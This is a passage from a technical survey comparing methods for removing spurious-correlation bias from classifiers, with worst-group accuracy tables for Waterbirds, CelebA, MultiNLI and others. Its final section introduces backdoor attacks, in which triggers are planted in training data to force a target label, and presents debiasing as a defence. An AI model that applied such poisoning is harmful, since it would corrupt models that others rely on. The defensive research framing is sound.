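Where the bias was weak, rare or absent, DiD brought Learning from Failure's results back towards those of ordinary training but never above them. It mostly removed harm that Learning from Failure had caused, and on unbiased Corrupted CIFAR-10 the final model was still more than ten points worse than with ordinary training. The results also depend heavily on patch size. With one biased corruption, patches 8 pixels wide gave 63.06%, but patches 4 and 16 pixels wide gave 55.40% and 53.69%, close to the result without shuffling.

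Kuang and colleagues tested DiD on six more datasets. It raised the accuracy of Learning from Failure by about three points on BAR (the set of action photographs) and NICO (animals in varying surroundings). For NICO, that gain is no larger than the variation between runs. On the other four datasets, they combined DiD with Just Train Twice. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | JTT with DiD | Group DRO (uses bias labels) |
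|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31% | 65.26% | 82.71% | 83.49% |
| CelebA | 45.56% | 73.13% | 81.63% | 91.49% |
| CivilComments | 50.87% | 59.49% | 65.90% | 80.20% |
| MultiNLI | 76.41% | 73.02% | 75.73% | 78.67% |

The gains on the first three are substantial. On MultiNLI, both versions of Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training. Liu and colleagues had found an improvement there, but their ordinary model started from a lower score.

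### When the task cue is the easier one

A biased model built by stopping training early or amplifying early predictions learns whichever cue is easiest, and that may be the task cue. Mucsányi and colleagues note that tasks are "always defined by humans". If one person wanted to classify the same coloured digits by shape and another by colour, both would get the same biased model.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, tested this with a two-class version of Coloured MNIST. In the training images, the label agrees with the shape 75% of the time and with the colour 85% of the time. The task cue is shape in one version of the test and colour in the other. In each version, the other cue agrees with the label in only 10% of test images.

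Two methods in the table use *environments*, which are subsets of the data collected under different conditions. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses environment labels to look for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) works without these labels. It trains a biased model in the ordinary way, uses it to divide the data into environments, and then looks for features that work in all of them.

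| Method | Test accuracy, shape is the task | Test accuracy, colour is the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the task cue alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

A model that used only colour would score 10% in the first column and 85% in the second, and one that used only shape would score about 75% and 10%. EIIL evidently switched to shape both times. As a result, it scored 62 points lower than ordinary training when colour was the task.

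Learning from Failure seems to have relied mainly on colour in both versions, even when colour was misleading, and it lost six points when colour was right. This may be because a quarter of the labels contradict the shape, so many high-loss examples act like mislabelled ones.

Another test, on CelebA, used smiling as the target and gender as the bias cue. Learning from Failure reached 52.97% accuracy on average and 44.38% in the worst case, while ordinary training reached 70.76% and 47.58%. The final model from Learning from Failure was only 59.89% accurate on the training data, so it had hardly learned the task. The biased model may have learned to recognise smiles as well as gender, but Lin and colleagues did not check this.

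Pretraining makes this failure more likely, because a network may already know the task, as the ImageNet-pretrained one did with dogs and cats.

The best reply is to give the biased model some information about the task. Debias in Destruction does this by choosing what to destroy in the images. For CelebA, where the task was to classify hair colour, Kuang and colleagues turned the images grey instead of shuffling patches, because shuffled patches still show whether someone is blond. The designer doesn't need to know what the bias cue is, but must know the task cue well enough to remove it without also removing the bias cue. Shuffling patches would work badly if the bias cue were a shape.

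### When the data fit two explanations

No method that uses only images and labels could have done well on both of Lin and colleagues' tests, because the training data in the two versions have the same distribution:

| Shape agrees with the label | Colour agrees with the label | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

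Two processes produce these shares. In the first, the shape determines the label, with 25% noise, and the colour then follows the label in 80% of images from one environment and 90% from another. In the second, the colour determines the label, with 15% noise, and the shape then follows the label in 80% of images from one environment and 70% from another. If the two environments are equally large, mixing them gives the same table under both processes. Environment labels make the processes easy to distinguish, because shape is equally reliable in both environments under the first process, while colour is equally reliable in both under the second.

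Lin and colleagues prove that this example reflects a general problem. They call a feature *invariant* if it directly causes the label, and *spurious* otherwise. For any distribution of inputs and labels of the kind they study, another process produces exactly the same distribution, but its invariant features include some that were spurious in the original process. Therefore, no number of examples is enough to identify the invariant features from inputs and labels alone.

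This result is stronger than the familiar point about perfect correlation. Shape and colour disagree in many of the table's images, so a network can easily tell the two cues apart, but nothing in the images determines which cue it should use. Conflicting examples help Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice only when combined with the assumption that the biased model has found the wrong cue. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions openly, but do not conclude that the methods are useless.

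They also propose a way to add the missing information. Their method, ZIN, uses an extra variable Z recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. One network divides the examples into K environments using only Z, while the rest of the system learns features Φ and a classifier h by minimising

R(h, Φ) + λ Σ_k [R_k(h, Φ) − R_k(h_k, Φ)]

Here R is the average loss, R_k is the loss in environment k, and h_k is a classifier fitted to that environment alone. The bracket is large when the relationship between the features and the label differs between environments. Training adjusts the division into environments to maximize this penalty, and the features to minimize the total.

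Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, ZIN finds the right features if Z meets two conditions, and that it fails if either is violated:

- Once one knows the invariant features, Z gives no further information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on Z changes how well that feature predicts the label.

On the smiling task, ZIN never received the gender labels. Its worst-case accuracy was 47.62% when Z was one other annotation, such as whether the person looked young, 63.47% with four annotations and 67.27% with seven. IRM, which used gender, reached 75.03%. When models trained on other continents classified land cover in Africa, ZIN scored 66.06% with location as Z and 62.50% with climate, compared with 58.31% for ordinary training. Climate helps predict what grows somewhere, so it violates the first condition. Someone still has to judge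 whether a variable is suitable, which again requires knowledge from outside the data.

### Training models to disagree

Unlabelled data from the setting where people will use the model may also provide information. The rules "frog or bird" and "swamp or sky" give different answers for a photograph of a frog against the sky, but without a label, the photograph does not show which answer is right. Training can use such images to find both rules, and a person can then choose between them.

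DivDis, the method that Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed, trains one network with several output layers, or heads. It minimises

Σ_i L(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i KL(P(f_i), P(y))

The first term is the task loss of each head on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between the predictions of each pair of heads on the unlabelled data, which is zero when the predictions are independent. The third keeps a head from giving nearly every unlabelled image the same class. Mutual information works better than a count of disagreements, because a head could disagree with another on every image by using the same cue and giving the opposite answer.

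ReBias also encourages independence, but on the training data, where a correct shape model and a colour model cannot be independent. DivDis avoids this conflict only if shape and colour are uncorrelated in the unlabelled images.

To choose a head, DivDis selects the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, asks a person to label a few of them (16 by default), and keeps the head that gets the most right. In a test where each image showed a digit beside a photograph, one label was enough. A person can also look at heat maps of the image regions each head uses. In one example from that test, one map highlighted the digit and the other highlighted the photograph.

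To test perfect correlation, Lee and colleagues removed every conflicting example from the labelled training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset (label and bias cue) | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird and background) | 7.0% | 26.5% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA (open mouth and lipstick) | 57.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA (attractive and smiling) | 41.1% | 59.8% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
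| MultiNLI (entailment and negation) | 22.8% | 40.5% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

The other methods were expected to fail because they had no unlabelled data to learn from and no conflicting examples to give more weight. A better comparison is with two independently trained networks, with a person choosing between them in the same way. This gave only 36.0% on Waterbirds, so most of the benefit comes from training the heads to disagree. When conflicting examples are available, other methods can do better than DivDis. On the standard CelebA task, Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, and DivDis had 55.0%.

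The gain was also small on a naturally occurring bias. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain used to treat it, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. On patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC, a score for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.717 to 0.737.

D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains one model in the ordinary way and then a second one against it. With two classes, the second model's loss has an extra term for each unlabelled image:

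A = −log(p₁ · (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁) · p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for the same class. The term is 1.71 if both are 0.9, and falls to 0.20 if the second model gives 0.1 instead. Pagliardini and colleagues first tried training both models together, but found this unstable.

The method provably works in a simple case. Suppose that colour and shape each have two values and always agree with the label in training, and that the first model uses only colour. In the unlabelled data, colour and shape sometimes indicate different labels. To disagree with the first model on those images, the second model has to give the label that matches the shape. It also has to be right on the training images, where shape always matches the label, so it ends up using shape.

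On coloured digits with a perfect correlation between colour and label, D-BAT raised accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2%. On images that pair a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 73.3% when the unlabelled images came from the test distribution, but only to 58.0% when they showed other objects, such as frogs and cats. On natural data, accuracy in detecting cancer in tissue from new hospitals rose from 80.3% to 93.1%, but accuracy on a set of household objects rose only from 50.4% to 51.1%.

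Unlabelled data can also introduce a new shortcut. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second model can use the same cue as the first on the training images and give the opposite answer everywhere else. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method then fails to produce models that use different cues.

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) train a set of similar models without unlabelled data. They penalise alignment between the models' *input gradients*, which describe how a model's output changes when each part of its input changes. For example, one linear model might have a weight of 1 on shape and 0 on colour, and another the reverse. Their input gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal, so there is no penalty even if shape and colour are correlated in the data. The independence penalty in ReBias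 would penalise the same pair if the cues were correlated. In real images, two cues often share the same pixels, so input gradients separate them less cleanly.

The penalty does not show which model is right. Teney and colleagues state that generalising to new distributions requires information beyond ordinary training examples. Their method reached only 33.4% with two models on Waterbirds with a perfect correlation, but that figure comes from a reimplementation by Lee and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own method.

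All three methods treat the models as candidates, whereas Learning from Failure and ReBias assume in advance that one model is biased and discard it after training. If the task turned out to be recognising colour, a person using D-BAT could keep the first model. However, someone must supply labels or inspect the models to choose between them, and DivDis and D-BAT also need suitable unlabelled data.

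### Several bias cues

Suppose that in a set of digit images, the background colour matches the digit in 99% of images and a border pattern matches it in 98%, with the mismatches independent of each other. A biased model learns the colour. Weighting the images then makes colour and digit unrelated, but the border still matches the digit in 98% of the weighted data. The border is now the best shortcut available to the final model, whereas a network trained in the ordinary way might have ignored it because colour was slightly more reliable.

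Something similar may explain why BERT's accuracy on HANS fell by 1.5 points when Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained it against a hypothesis-only model. But scores on HANS vary between runs, so a drop this small is weak evidence that avoiding one cue made BERT rely more on the other.

A test with image collages shows more clearly how many cues a set of models can find. Each collage combines a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing and a small photograph of an object. In the training data, all four predict the label perfectly. In the test data, the four are unrelated, and the test measures how well the best model in the set predicts each one. There are two classes, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

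| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Orthogonal gradients, 8 models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Orthogonal gradients, 16 models | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |

All the methods find the digit, and none gets close to the upper bound for the object. If the object were the task and the biased model relied on the digit, a final model that differed from it could use the house number instead of the object. Even choosing the best of 16 models would give only 58.4%. The collages are an extreme case, since no training image separates any of the cues. This test also didn't involve training a final model against a biased one.

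One response is to use more models. Lee and colleagues note that the number of heads has to suit the number of cues, which a designer may not know, and each added head is another candidate the labelled examples have to rule out. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained against two biased models at once, but this is an option only for cues that someone can name in advance.

### Bias that stays in the representations

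A final model can resist a bias cue in its answers and still represent the cue internally. Mendelson and Belinkov found this for word overlap, which was even easier to detect in the model's representations after debiasing. This result does not contradict the fourth premise, which concerns what the final model uses, but it is evidence against the stronger claim that these methods remove the bias cue from a model's internal representations.

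A possible explanation is that a model has to recognise a cue to discount it. In the Dependent test of Clark and colleagues, the final model learned to answer against the misleading token, which required detecting that token. Training with extra weight on conflicting examples may have a similar effect, since many of those examples are sentence pairs with high overlap and no entailment. To classify them, a network needs to represent both the overlap and whatever distinguishes these pairs from true entailments.

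This matters if someone reuses the model. A new output layer trained on the same internal representations could easily use the overlap cue if overlap again predicts the label in the new data. Improved accuracy on HANS is therefore evidence about how the model behaves as trained, not after further training.

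## Comparison with methods that use bias labels

A biased model has to guess which training examples are conflicting, whereas a bias label says so directly. Such labels cost money, and someone has to know which cue to label. One can order methods by what a person must supply beyond the class labels:

- *Nothing*. Ordinary training works like this. So do a few methods that search a finished network for bias cues.
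- *The kind of bias*. ReBias needs a cue that shows in small patches, and Learning from Failure needs a cue that the network learns first.
- *Bias labels on a validation set*. Just Train Twice uses them to choose its settings, and last-layer retraining fits part of the model to them.
- *Bias labels on the training set*. Group DRO, group balancing and adversarial removal need these.

### Group DRO

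Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest one. If group g has n_g training examples, the objective is

min over f of max over g of R_g, where R_g = (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} loss(f(x_i), y_i).

Sagawa and colleagues minimise the loss on the worst group because they want the model to do well on any mixture of the groups. If a fraction q_g of the test examples comes from group g, and R_g is the expected loss on that group, the overall expected loss is Σ_g q_g R_g. This weighted average is at most the largest R_g, and it equals the largest R_g when every test example comes from the worst group. Minimising the worst group's loss therefore minimises the highest expected loss that any mixture could produce. The method requires group labels during training but not at test time.

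The objective stops working once a network has memorised its training data, because every group's loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues compared worst-group test accuracy with and without measures that prevent such memorisation.

| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, Group DRO | MultiNLI, ordinary | MultiNLI, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
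| Default settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

At default settings, the group labels made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. Group DRO worked with penalties 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength. The same penalties made ordinary training worse on the smallest groups, since a network that can no longer fit every example stops fitting the rare ones first.

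Models also generalise less well to small groups. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to testing for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is tuned. For groups of 56 and 3,498 images, the added terms are 0.134C and 0.017C, so training gives more weight to the small group.

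### Group balancing

A simpler way to use the same labels is to give every group the same total weight. With m groups, each example in a group that makes up a share s of the data gets the weight 1/(m · s). The table lists these weights for Waterbirds.

| Group | Images | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 |
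| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.1 |

Alternatively, one can discard images until each of the four groups has 56, which leaves only 224. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) cite earlier work in which both approaches, when carefully tuned, were competitive with more complicated methods.

Balancing fixes the weights in advance by group size, while Group DRO adjusts them according to each group's loss. If waterbirds on land were rare but easy to recognise, balancing would still give each of them 21.4 times the average weight, whereas Group DRO would shift weight to a harder group.

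### Adversarial removal

Adversarial methods try to remove the bias cue from the network's internal features. An encoder E turns the input into features, a classifier C predicts the label y from them, and an adversary D tries to predict the bias label b from the same features. A common form of the objective is

min over E and C, max over D, of L(C(E(x)), y) − λ · L(D(E(x)), b).

The adversary learns to recognise the cue from the encoder's features, and the encoder learns to make this difficult. If no adversary could recover the colour from the features, the classifier could not use colour either. However, this goal conflicts with the task when the data is biased, as does the independence penalty in ReBias.

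De Moura Matos and colleagues use a related idea in BISE, their method for pruning a biased network. They attach an auxiliary classifier that predicts the bias cue, and penalise the mutual information between its predictions and the true bias labels. To reduce the conflict with the task, they propose measuring this mutual information only on conflicting examples. If the auxiliary classifier is perfect, this quantity is an upper bound on the mutual information between the main model's predictions and the cue. They acknowledge that the classifier is not guaranteed to be perfect, and a weak one could make the features seem to contain less information about the cue than they do.

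On Biased MNIST with 99% aligned images, they tested the penalty and group balancing separately.

| Objective used for pruning | Unbiased accuracy | Share of network removed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.9% | 5.8% |
| Penalty only | 91.1% | 18.7% |
| Balancing only | 96.0% | 18.5% |
| Both | 96.1% | 20.9% |

Balancing accounted for all of the gain in accuracy, and the penalty mainly made the network smaller. A new classifier trained on the features could still predict colour with 82.1% accuracy after pruning, down from 97.6% before and far above the 10% expected from guessing. This is only one way of removing a cue, so the result does not show how well other adversarial methods work.

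### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that an ordinary network has often learned the task cue already, and that its last layer simply gives the bias cue too much weight. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way. Everything before its last layer turns an input into a list of features z, and the last layer scores each class by a weighted sum of them.
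2. Compute z for a small held-out set in which all groups are equally large.
3. Fit a new last layer to these features by logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the method as requiring the balanced set. Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out examples worked considerably better than reused training examples. This is plausible because the network has already fitted the training examples, including the conflicting ones.

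The researchers tested ordinary networks on Waterbirds images with the background replaced by plain grey, to check whether the networks had learned to recognise birds. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
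| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a conflicting image recognised birds almost as well as the others once the backgrounds were removed. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied some of the bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tested smaller networks on pairs of stacked pictures. The top picture, a 0 or a 1, was the bias cue, and the bottom one was a harder digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle.

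When the top picture always matched the label in training, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0%. A linear classifier fitted to their features could still recognise the harder digits and the clothing well, but vehicles became recognisable only when at least 1% of the training images were conflicting. Last-layer retraining can only bring out a task cue that the network has already learned.

BISE had a similar limit on Biased MNIST when 99.9% of the images were bias-aligned. The ordinary network scored 10.0%, and pruning it using bias labels raised this only to 15.7%. Training the pruned network further with group weights raised the score to 60.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points. The original network had probably learned little about shape, so its weights had to change.

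### Learning from Failure against Group DRO

Nam and colleagues compared their method, which trains without bias labels, with Group DRO. The table gives unbiased accuracy.

| Aligned share | Coloured MNIST, LfF | Coloured MNIST, Group DRO | Corrupted CIFAR-10 (first version), LfF | Group DRO | Corrupted CIFAR-10 (second version), LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.39% | 84.50% | 59.95% | 53.15% | 58.57% | 57.92% |
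| 98% | 80.48% | 76.30% | 49.43% | 40.19% | 48.75% | 46.12% |
| 99% | 74.01% | 71.33% | 41.37% | 32.11% | 41.29% | 39.57% |
| 99.5% | 63.39% | 59.67% | 31.66% | 29.26% | 34.11% | 34.25% |

Learning from Failure scored higher in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. At 99.5% on Coloured MNIST, for example, the standard deviations were 1.97 and 2.73 points.

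On CelebA, with gender as the bias cue, the results were closer. Because there are two labels and two genders, unbiased accuracy is the unweighted average of accuracy on aligned and conflicting faces. The aligned column below can therefore be calculated from the other two.

| Target and method | Unbiased | Conflicting | Aligned (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, LfF | 84.24% | 81.24% | 87.2% |
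| Hair colour, Group DRO | 85.43% | 83.40% | 87.5% |
| Heavy make-up, LfF | 66.20% | 45.48% | 86.9% |
| Heavy make-up, Group DRO | 64.88% | 50.24% | 79.5% |

Nam and colleagues explain the make-up result by noting that Group DRO optimises for the worst group rather than the average over groups. The results fit this explanation. Group DRO did about five points better on conflicting faces, which it was meant to improve, but about seven points worse on aligned ones, so its average was lower.

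This cannot explain the result on Coloured MNIST, where Learning from Failure was also more accurate on conflicting images, with 63.49% against 57.07% for Group DRO when 99.5% of the training images were aligned. Group DRO's two scores imply about 83% accuracy on aligned images, compared with 62% for Learning from Failure, so the trade-off was reversed, with Group DRO doing better on the easy groups.

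One possible reason is the size of the groups. If the training set has MNIST's usual 60,000 images, 300 of them are conflicting, and these fall into 90 groups of about three images each. A network can memorise three images quickly, and then their group has almost no loss and no longer affects training. Learning from Failure doesn't divide the conflicting images into groups, so it doesn't depend on the loss of any three images. Another possible reason is regularisation, since Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO did little in the default settings they tested.

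### Just Train Twice against Group DRO

Liu and colleagues treat Group DRO as an upper bound on what a method can achieve without group labels in training. Results from Nam and colleagues show that this bound can be exceeded, but Group DRO did better on all four datasets used for Just Train Twice. The fourth column below shows how much of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO Just Train Twice closed.

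| Dataset | Worst group, JTT | Worst group, Group DRO | Share of gap closed | Average, JTT | Average, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% | 78.6% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% | 91.1% | 88.9% |

Averaged over the four datasets, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap. It raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points compared with ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. Group DRO lost 2.8 points, so on these datasets the labels also reduced the loss in average accuracy.

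CivilComments inflates the average share of the gap closed, which is 75% with that dataset and 68% without it. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy there on 16 overlapping groups, but they trained Group DRO on four broader groups because it was not designed for overlapping ones. They also note that simply balancing toxic and harmless comments did about as well as Group DRO.

### Old figures in new tables

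New papers still report the same results for Waterbirds and CelebA. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) compare their method with three others by worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Bias labels | Part retrained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | – | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Concept suppression (Vitry and colleagues) | None | None | 63.8% | 53.8% |
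| Just Train Twice | Validation | Whole network | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | Whole network | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Validation | Last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Vitry and colleagues took the last three rows from Kirichenko and colleagues instead of making new measurements, and the figures for Just Train Twice and Group DRO are identical to those Liu and colleagues published in 2021. All three use ResNet-50, while the first two rows use the smaller ResNet-18 on Waterbirds. The table is reasonable evidence that retraining with labels helps a great deal, but the 1.5-point gap between last-layer retraining and Group DRO means little because the two figures come from separate studies.

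The method in the second row works on an already trained network. It splits the network's internal activations into *concepts*, such as open water or dense leaves, and calculates how these would have to change to correct each misclassified image. It treats a concept as suspicious if the correction tends to add it when the network has missed a class and remove it when the network has wrongly predicted that class. It then suppresses the suspicious concepts at test time. Suppressing the same number of random concepts gave only 43.7% on Waterbirds and 45.4% on CelebA. On Coloured MNIST, suppression did not reliably help.

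Comparing scores across papers can mislead. Three studies report 33.4%, 48.55% and 66.1% for ordinary training on Biased MNIST at the same correlation of 0.997, so a method's apparent gain depends heavily on which baseline is used. On CivilComments, Group DRO scores 69.9% in the tests by Liu and colleagues and 80.4% in a table compiled by De Moura Matos and colleagues, which uses a coarser definition of the groups. Its lead over Just Train Twice is 0.6 points in the tests and more than 12 in the table. De Moura Matos and colleagues also seem to have swapped two RUBi scores in their Biased MNIST table, which gives 43.0% at 0.995 and 90.4% at 0.997, while Bahng and colleagues reported the reverse.

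A fair comparison would give every method the same pretrained network and the same number of tuning runs. The UrbanCars results of Mertia and colleagues suggest that the choice of network can matter more than the choice of method.

### One method with and without labels

BISE offers a cleaner test of what bias labels add, because De Moura Matos and colleagues ran the same method with and without them. The method learns only one number for each neuron or filter, which determines whether to keep it. On Biased MNIST, it learns 240 numbers for a network with 531,210 weights. The version without bias labels trains a second network for one pass over the data and uses its predictions as guessed bias labels. This second network is a biased model of the kind that Just Train Twice uses.

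| Data | Ordinary training | BISE, guessed labels | BISE, true labels | True labels and further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST, ρ = 0.990 | 88.9% | 95.8% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Biased MNIST, ρ = 0.995 | 75.1% | 92.0% | 92.2% | 96.3% |
| Biased MNIST, ρ = 0.997 | 66.1% | 90.4% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 76.5% | 87.5% | 89.7% | 91.8% |

On Biased MNIST, true labels added less than half a point, because the second network's predictions matched the colours almost perfectly. On CelebA they added 2.2 points, though the real difference may be larger because the result with guessed labels covers only the three best random seeds. Without a validation set to select the pruned network, the gap on CelebA was 5 points (85.1% against 90.1%).

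Bias labels should matter more when there are several bias cues, because a biased model may learn only one of them. Multi-Color MNIST has a different background colour on each side of the digit. In training, the left colour matches the digit in 99% of images and the right colour in 95%. The table shows accuracy separately for images where both colours match the digit, only the left matches, only the right matches, or neither matches.

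| Method | Both match | Only left matches | Only right matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0% | 97.2% | 30.3% | 5.2% |
| Learning from Failure | 99.6% | 4.7% | 98.6% | 5.1% |
| DebiAN | 100.0% | 95.6% | 76.5% | 16.0% |
| BISE with further training | 100.0% | 97.5% | 71.1% | 13.7% |

Ordinary training relied mainly on the left colour. Learning from Failure relied on the right colour instead, so its final model differed from the biased one without learning the digit. Bias labels for both colours did not solve the problem either. When neither colour matched, BISE, which uses those labels, did slightly worse than DebiAN, which has to discover the biases itself.

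### Bias labels used for tuning

Liu and colleagues measured how much methods that train without bias labels improve when those labels are used to choose settings. They tuned each of three methods twice, once for average accuracy on the validation set and once for worst-group accuracy. Only the second requires bias labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
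|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned without bias labels, Just Train Twice was about as accurate on the worst group as the ordinary networks of Sagawa and colleagues, which scored 60.0% and 41.1% at default settings. Learning from Failure did worse than those networks. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ, but nearly all the benefit of both methods seems to depend on having bias labels in the validation set. Tuning for average accuracy typically favours weaker regularisation and longer training, which let the network memorise the conflicting examples.

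Validation labels can matter even when a method already has bias labels for training. On CivilComments, BISE reached 80.4% worst-group accuracy when De Moura Matos and colleagues selected the pruned network using validation data, and 67.9% when they kept the last one. On CelebA, the choice made no real difference.

Some later methods avoid validation labels. Echoes, for instance, uses the result of the last training pass. BISE with guessed labels and no selection still reached 90.0% on Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.997, far above ordinary training. Vitry and colleagues cite other work that also guesses the groups in the validation set, then selects a model by its accuracy on the guessed group where it does worst. This works only if the guesses are good, because if the biased model has missed a cue, the guessed groups will not reveal that the final model relies on it.

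Researchers can also introduce supervision when they design a method. Vitry and colleagues set the number of concepts and the threshold for suspicion partly by checking which concepts in Waterbirds showed the background rather than the bird. A user needs no bias labels, but the settings came from data where the researchers already knew the bias. Their CelebA result is more convincing in this respect because they reused the Waterbirds settings unchanged.

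### When a few labels are worth buying

Bias labels help only if someone can name the cue. Gender labels, for example, will not show that a model relies on image quality. When nobody knows the cue, a method that finds suspicious concepts or lists a biased model's errors may help people decide what to label.

Once there is a candidate bias, validation labels are probably the best labels to collect first. They show whether the data are biased enough to justify any of these methods, since Learning from Failure can make a model much worse on unbiased data. They also make tuning possible, and it may take fewer labels than the standard datasets provide. When Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice on a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, worst-group accuracy was 86.9%, no lower than with the full set. With half as many images, it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, it was 82.2% with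 993 images. That result may be partly luck, because the sample contains only eight or nine blond men if it has the same composition as the training set.

The biased model can reduce the number of labels needed to find examples of a rare group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training data but 19.1% of the error set in Just Train Twice. Finding 20 of them would take about 1,700 labels on randomly chosen images and about 105 on images from the error set. The reduction would be much smaller on MultiNLI, where the worst group's share rises only from 1.0% to 2.2%. Images from the error set are harder than average, so they are better suited to training than to estimating a model's accuracy.

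Retraining the last layer takes only a small balanced set, and in the available figures it performs close to Group DRO, which needs labels on the whole training set. Full labelling makes more sense when the network has not learned the task cue, as with BISE at ρ = 0.999, because then the rest of the network has to be retrained too. The labels need not be perfect. De Moura Matos and colleagues replaced a share of the bias labels on Biased MNIST with random ones, and BISE still did better than ordinary training at every noise level they tried, though sometimes only slightly.

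## Uses against backdoors and in reward models

The bias cues discussed so far were accidents of how people collected photographs or wrote sentences. In a *backdoor attack*, someone plants the cue on purpose by adding a *trigger*, such as a rare word or a small patch of pixels, to some of the training examples and usually changing their labels to one chosen class, the *target*. A model trained on this data works normally on ordinary inputs but predicts the target when the trigger appears. Researchers judge a defence by the defended model's *clean accuracy*, its accuracy on ordinary test data, and its *attack success rate*, the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the target.

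A trigger is a bias cue, since it predicts the label without being part of the task. Unlike the colours in Biased MNIST, it appears in only a small part of the data, often 5% or 10%. The final model can learn the task from all the other examples, so a defence doesn't need any bias-conflicting ones. It also loses little by ignoring the triggered examples completely, because most of their labels are wrong. Wrong labels were a danger for Just Train Twice, but here the biased model learns to predict them, so the same kind of weighting removes them.

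The rarity of the trigger also creates a risk. Kuang and colleagues found that a biased model trained mostly on examples without a shortcut can learn the task from them, so a backdoor defence needs a biased model that can learn the trigger but little else.

### Why a small model learns the trigger first

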